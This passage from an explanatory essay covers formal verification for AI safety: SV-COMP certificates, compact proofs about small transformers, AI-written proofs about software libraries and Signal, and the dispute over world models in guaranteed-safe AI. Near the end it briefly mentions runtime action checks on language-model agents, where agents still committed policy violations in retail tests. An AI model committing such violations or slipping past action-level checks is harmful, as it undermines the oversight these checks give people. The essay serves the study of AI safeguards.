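Software verifiers have used certificates on a larger scale. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the SV-COMP competition, in which 61 verifiers worked on 36,402 problems about C programs. The verifiers supported their answers with certificates called *witnesses*, and 16 other programs, called validators, examined 229,118 of these. A violation witness describes a run of the program that goes wrong, while a correctness witness lists conditions that always hold at certain points in the program.

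Until 2025, validators had 15 minutes of processor time for each correctness witness, the same limit that verifiers had for solving the problem. The organisers cut this to 5 minutes in 2026. Validators need so much time because a correctness witness is often only a hint. For the level crossing, a validator given only the specification would have to find the missing condition about the signal and the gate by itself. The newest witness format lets a verifier mark its conditions as preserved at every step, which should make them easier to check. The format appeared too late for enough tools to support this feature in 2026.

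For some properties, the competition accepts no correctness witnesses. These include memory safety, which means that a program never accesses memory it shouldn't, and the absence of data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory at the same time in conflicting ways. Violation witnesses exist for both, but if a tool reports that a program has no such errors, users have to trust the tool.

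### Proofs based on how a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about neural networks by first working out how a network arrives at its answers. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of a few numbers.

Suppose the network takes four integers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy, but each additional integer makes the proof 64 times as long.

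The networks' attention gives the most weight to the largest number, and the rest of each network copies the number with the most weight. Proving these two facts separately takes on the order of 64³ steps, or about 262,000. Further simplifications bring this closer to 64², or about 4,000.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs. The shorter ones generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the networks actually had, though proofs that described the mechanism more faithfully gave better bounds. The mechanism doesn't explain everything in the weights. It leaves small errors without any pattern, and checking them one by one would make the proof long, so a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up in the harmful direction. If 100 errors each lie between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, the proof must allow for a total of 10, although random errors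 of this size would rarely add up to more than 2. Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of such errors a key challenge for this approach.

A proof about a language model cannot check every prompt individually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. A proof that covers them all has to be compact, which may make its bound too weak to be useful.

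### What AI provers have changed

Gross and Agrawal later worked on a much larger set of proofs, this time about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a formal methods company.

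Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests these libraries by *fuzzing*, or running them on many automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests' entry points. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could not establish this because there are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs.

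The proofs total about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read most of these lines, and nobody needs to, because the proof checker Rocq checks them. The specifications also took little work, because software converted the existing fuzz tests into them automatically. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, and wrote fixes for them.

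This is a big change in a short time. As recently as May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified code as so expensive to write that companies rarely used it in production. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) also says formal verification has historically been too expensive for almost everyone.

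Google DeepMind followed in November with proofs about the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines for the proof checker Lean. One property they establish is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Earlier proofs about widely used protocols of this kind had not shown that such guarantees hold for the unmodified code people run.

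Finding these proofs still takes far more computation than writing down the final version. A comparison from mathematics gives some idea of the ratio. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. SiliconANGLE reports that the model generated 6 billion tokens, or about 460 for each line of the proof. A typical line of Lean has at most a few dozen tokens, so most of the output was probably planning and failed attempts, which the checker doesn't have to process.

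For the same reason, users don't have to trust the prover. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses AI provers from two companies to verify cryptographic code. Lean checks every proof, so a prover that produces a bogus proof can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted unless Lean has a bug.

### What better provers cannot do

AI provers can also find shorter proofs than conventional tools, because they can use richer kinds of reasoning. For example, if 41 trains are on a line with 40 sections, at least two must share a section. A typical SAT solver given this claim as a logical formula may need an astronomical number of steps. Most such solvers rely on a form of reasoning called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for problems of this type. Lean and Rocq both allow a short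 proof that counts the trains and the sections. An AI prover may find an argument like this where a branch-and-bound verifier would go through billions of cases.

Unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, whether the proof is written in Lean or Rocq or as one of Marabou's trees. A better prover spends less time on failed attempts, but it still has to write out the whole proof, and the checker still has to read it.

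The software proofs were long but manageable, probably because programmers usually have a reason to think that their code works. A program can safely copy a message into a buffer because an earlier line checks the message's length, and a proof can use the same reason. Nobody chooses a neural network's weights for such reasons, and the patternless errors that Gross and colleagues found suggest that some of a network's behaviour has no short explanation. Software is also easy to change. When a bug prevented Claude from proving that a library was safe, Claude could fix the bug and prove the corrected version safe. The closest equivalent for a network is to train it to be verifiable, which tends to make it less accurate.

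The 180 million lines of proofs about software are weak evidence that AI will soon verify large neural networks. They are better evidence that it will soon do action-level checks, which require proving claims that don't include the policy's weights.

### What people still have to check

A proof checker can be small, but it is only part of what users have to trust. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. If one of those lines is wrong, the proof may be valid but useless as evidence about Signal.

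Checking the statements and definitions now seems to take more human work than the proofs do. Succinct, a cryptography company, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that its staff spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of iterations. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a full cryptographic protocol can require people to read a thousand lines of Lean. No proof can show that these lines mean what their writers intended. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specification and modelling. Their company sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but Succinct's experience supports their conclusion.

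Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proving things about compiled code, as Anthropic did, reduces what people have to trust. The proof doesn't depend on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, and one model of the processor works for every programming language. The proof still depends on that model and on a model of how Linux runs programs. Keles also wants people to name the properties they have proved when they call software "formally verified". The libraries in Anthropic's project are a good example, because a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

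A verified program can still have bugs in the parts its proof leaves out. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) cites a test that ran a verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

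AI can help with the modelling too. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the program CPython defines what Python code means. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. The project has produced 4,071 accepted functions, about 16 per cent of CPython, and 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

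Each copy has been checked against the original by tests and reviews, but not proved to agree with it. This is a minor weakness for software, because the original is available and can be run tens of thousands of times in a few seconds. A model of a power grid or a human cell is much harder to test this way.

### The dispute over models of the world

This difference is central to the dispute over guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues think verification can be made feasible, largely because AI can do much of the work. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs were never the main problem. A proof establishes facts about a system of symbols, and those facts apply to the world only if the symbols describe it correctly. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, so better provers would not be enough.

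Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark in 2023, replied that we can design systems so that their safety is provable, and don't have to verify whatever systems happen to exist. This is a good answer to the common objection that the halting problem is undecidable. Undecidability means that no tool can settle every program, but people can still write a program together with its proof. The level crossing is an example, since its signals follow simple rules that make its safety easy to prove.

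Omohundro also thinks the physics is better understood than Dickson suggests. The known fundamental laws seem to cover everything in ordinary life, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. Others in the discussion replied that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't provide a usable model. Engineers rely on approximations that each suit one application, and they set the parameters by measurement. Nobody could use particle physics alone to predict in detail how water freezes under high pressure. Even for the braking car, the maximum deceleration in the proof would have to come from road tests.

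Another participant raised a problem with specifications. We can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that it never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a model of every such server, including its undiscovered bugs. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA can't harm anyone indirectly would be harder still, because it would require a model of the relevant biology.

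Omohundro's limited aim resolves some of this disagreement. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware against attacks by AI, and to let trusted systems check proofs supplied by untrusted AI systems. He doesn't claim that anyone could prove a brain-like AI system safe in everything it does. He reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and they were right. The proofs about the 123 libraries and about Signal are close to what he hoped for, but they don't address Dickson's main objection, which would stand even if proofs took no effort or computation.

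Computation was rarely the problem in the action checks described earlier. On the worst of the Munich drives, most of the unjustified interventions came from gaps in the model, not from the software that did the calculations. In Yu and colleagues' tests of language-model agents, each check was almost instant, and about half of the remaining retail violations involved parts of the policy that no rule covered.

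Computation is clearly the bottleneck when the goal is to verify a network itself. Nobody disputes the specifications for the balanced pole or the vision transformers, for example, yet today's tools can't fully verify either. Dickson's objection therefore applies best to systems whose proofs are already feasible.

The 2024 plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had three parts: tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, AI systems to help with the modelling and the proofs, and trials in real industries. The revised plan leaves the search for proofs to AI, which fits the view that general-purpose AI can increasingly do this search, while the languages, models and checkers have to be built specifically. But a plan can't show how hard the modelling will be. For a power grid, engineers still have to decide which faults the world model includes and how likely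 each one is, and a proof checker can't detect whether they have left one out.
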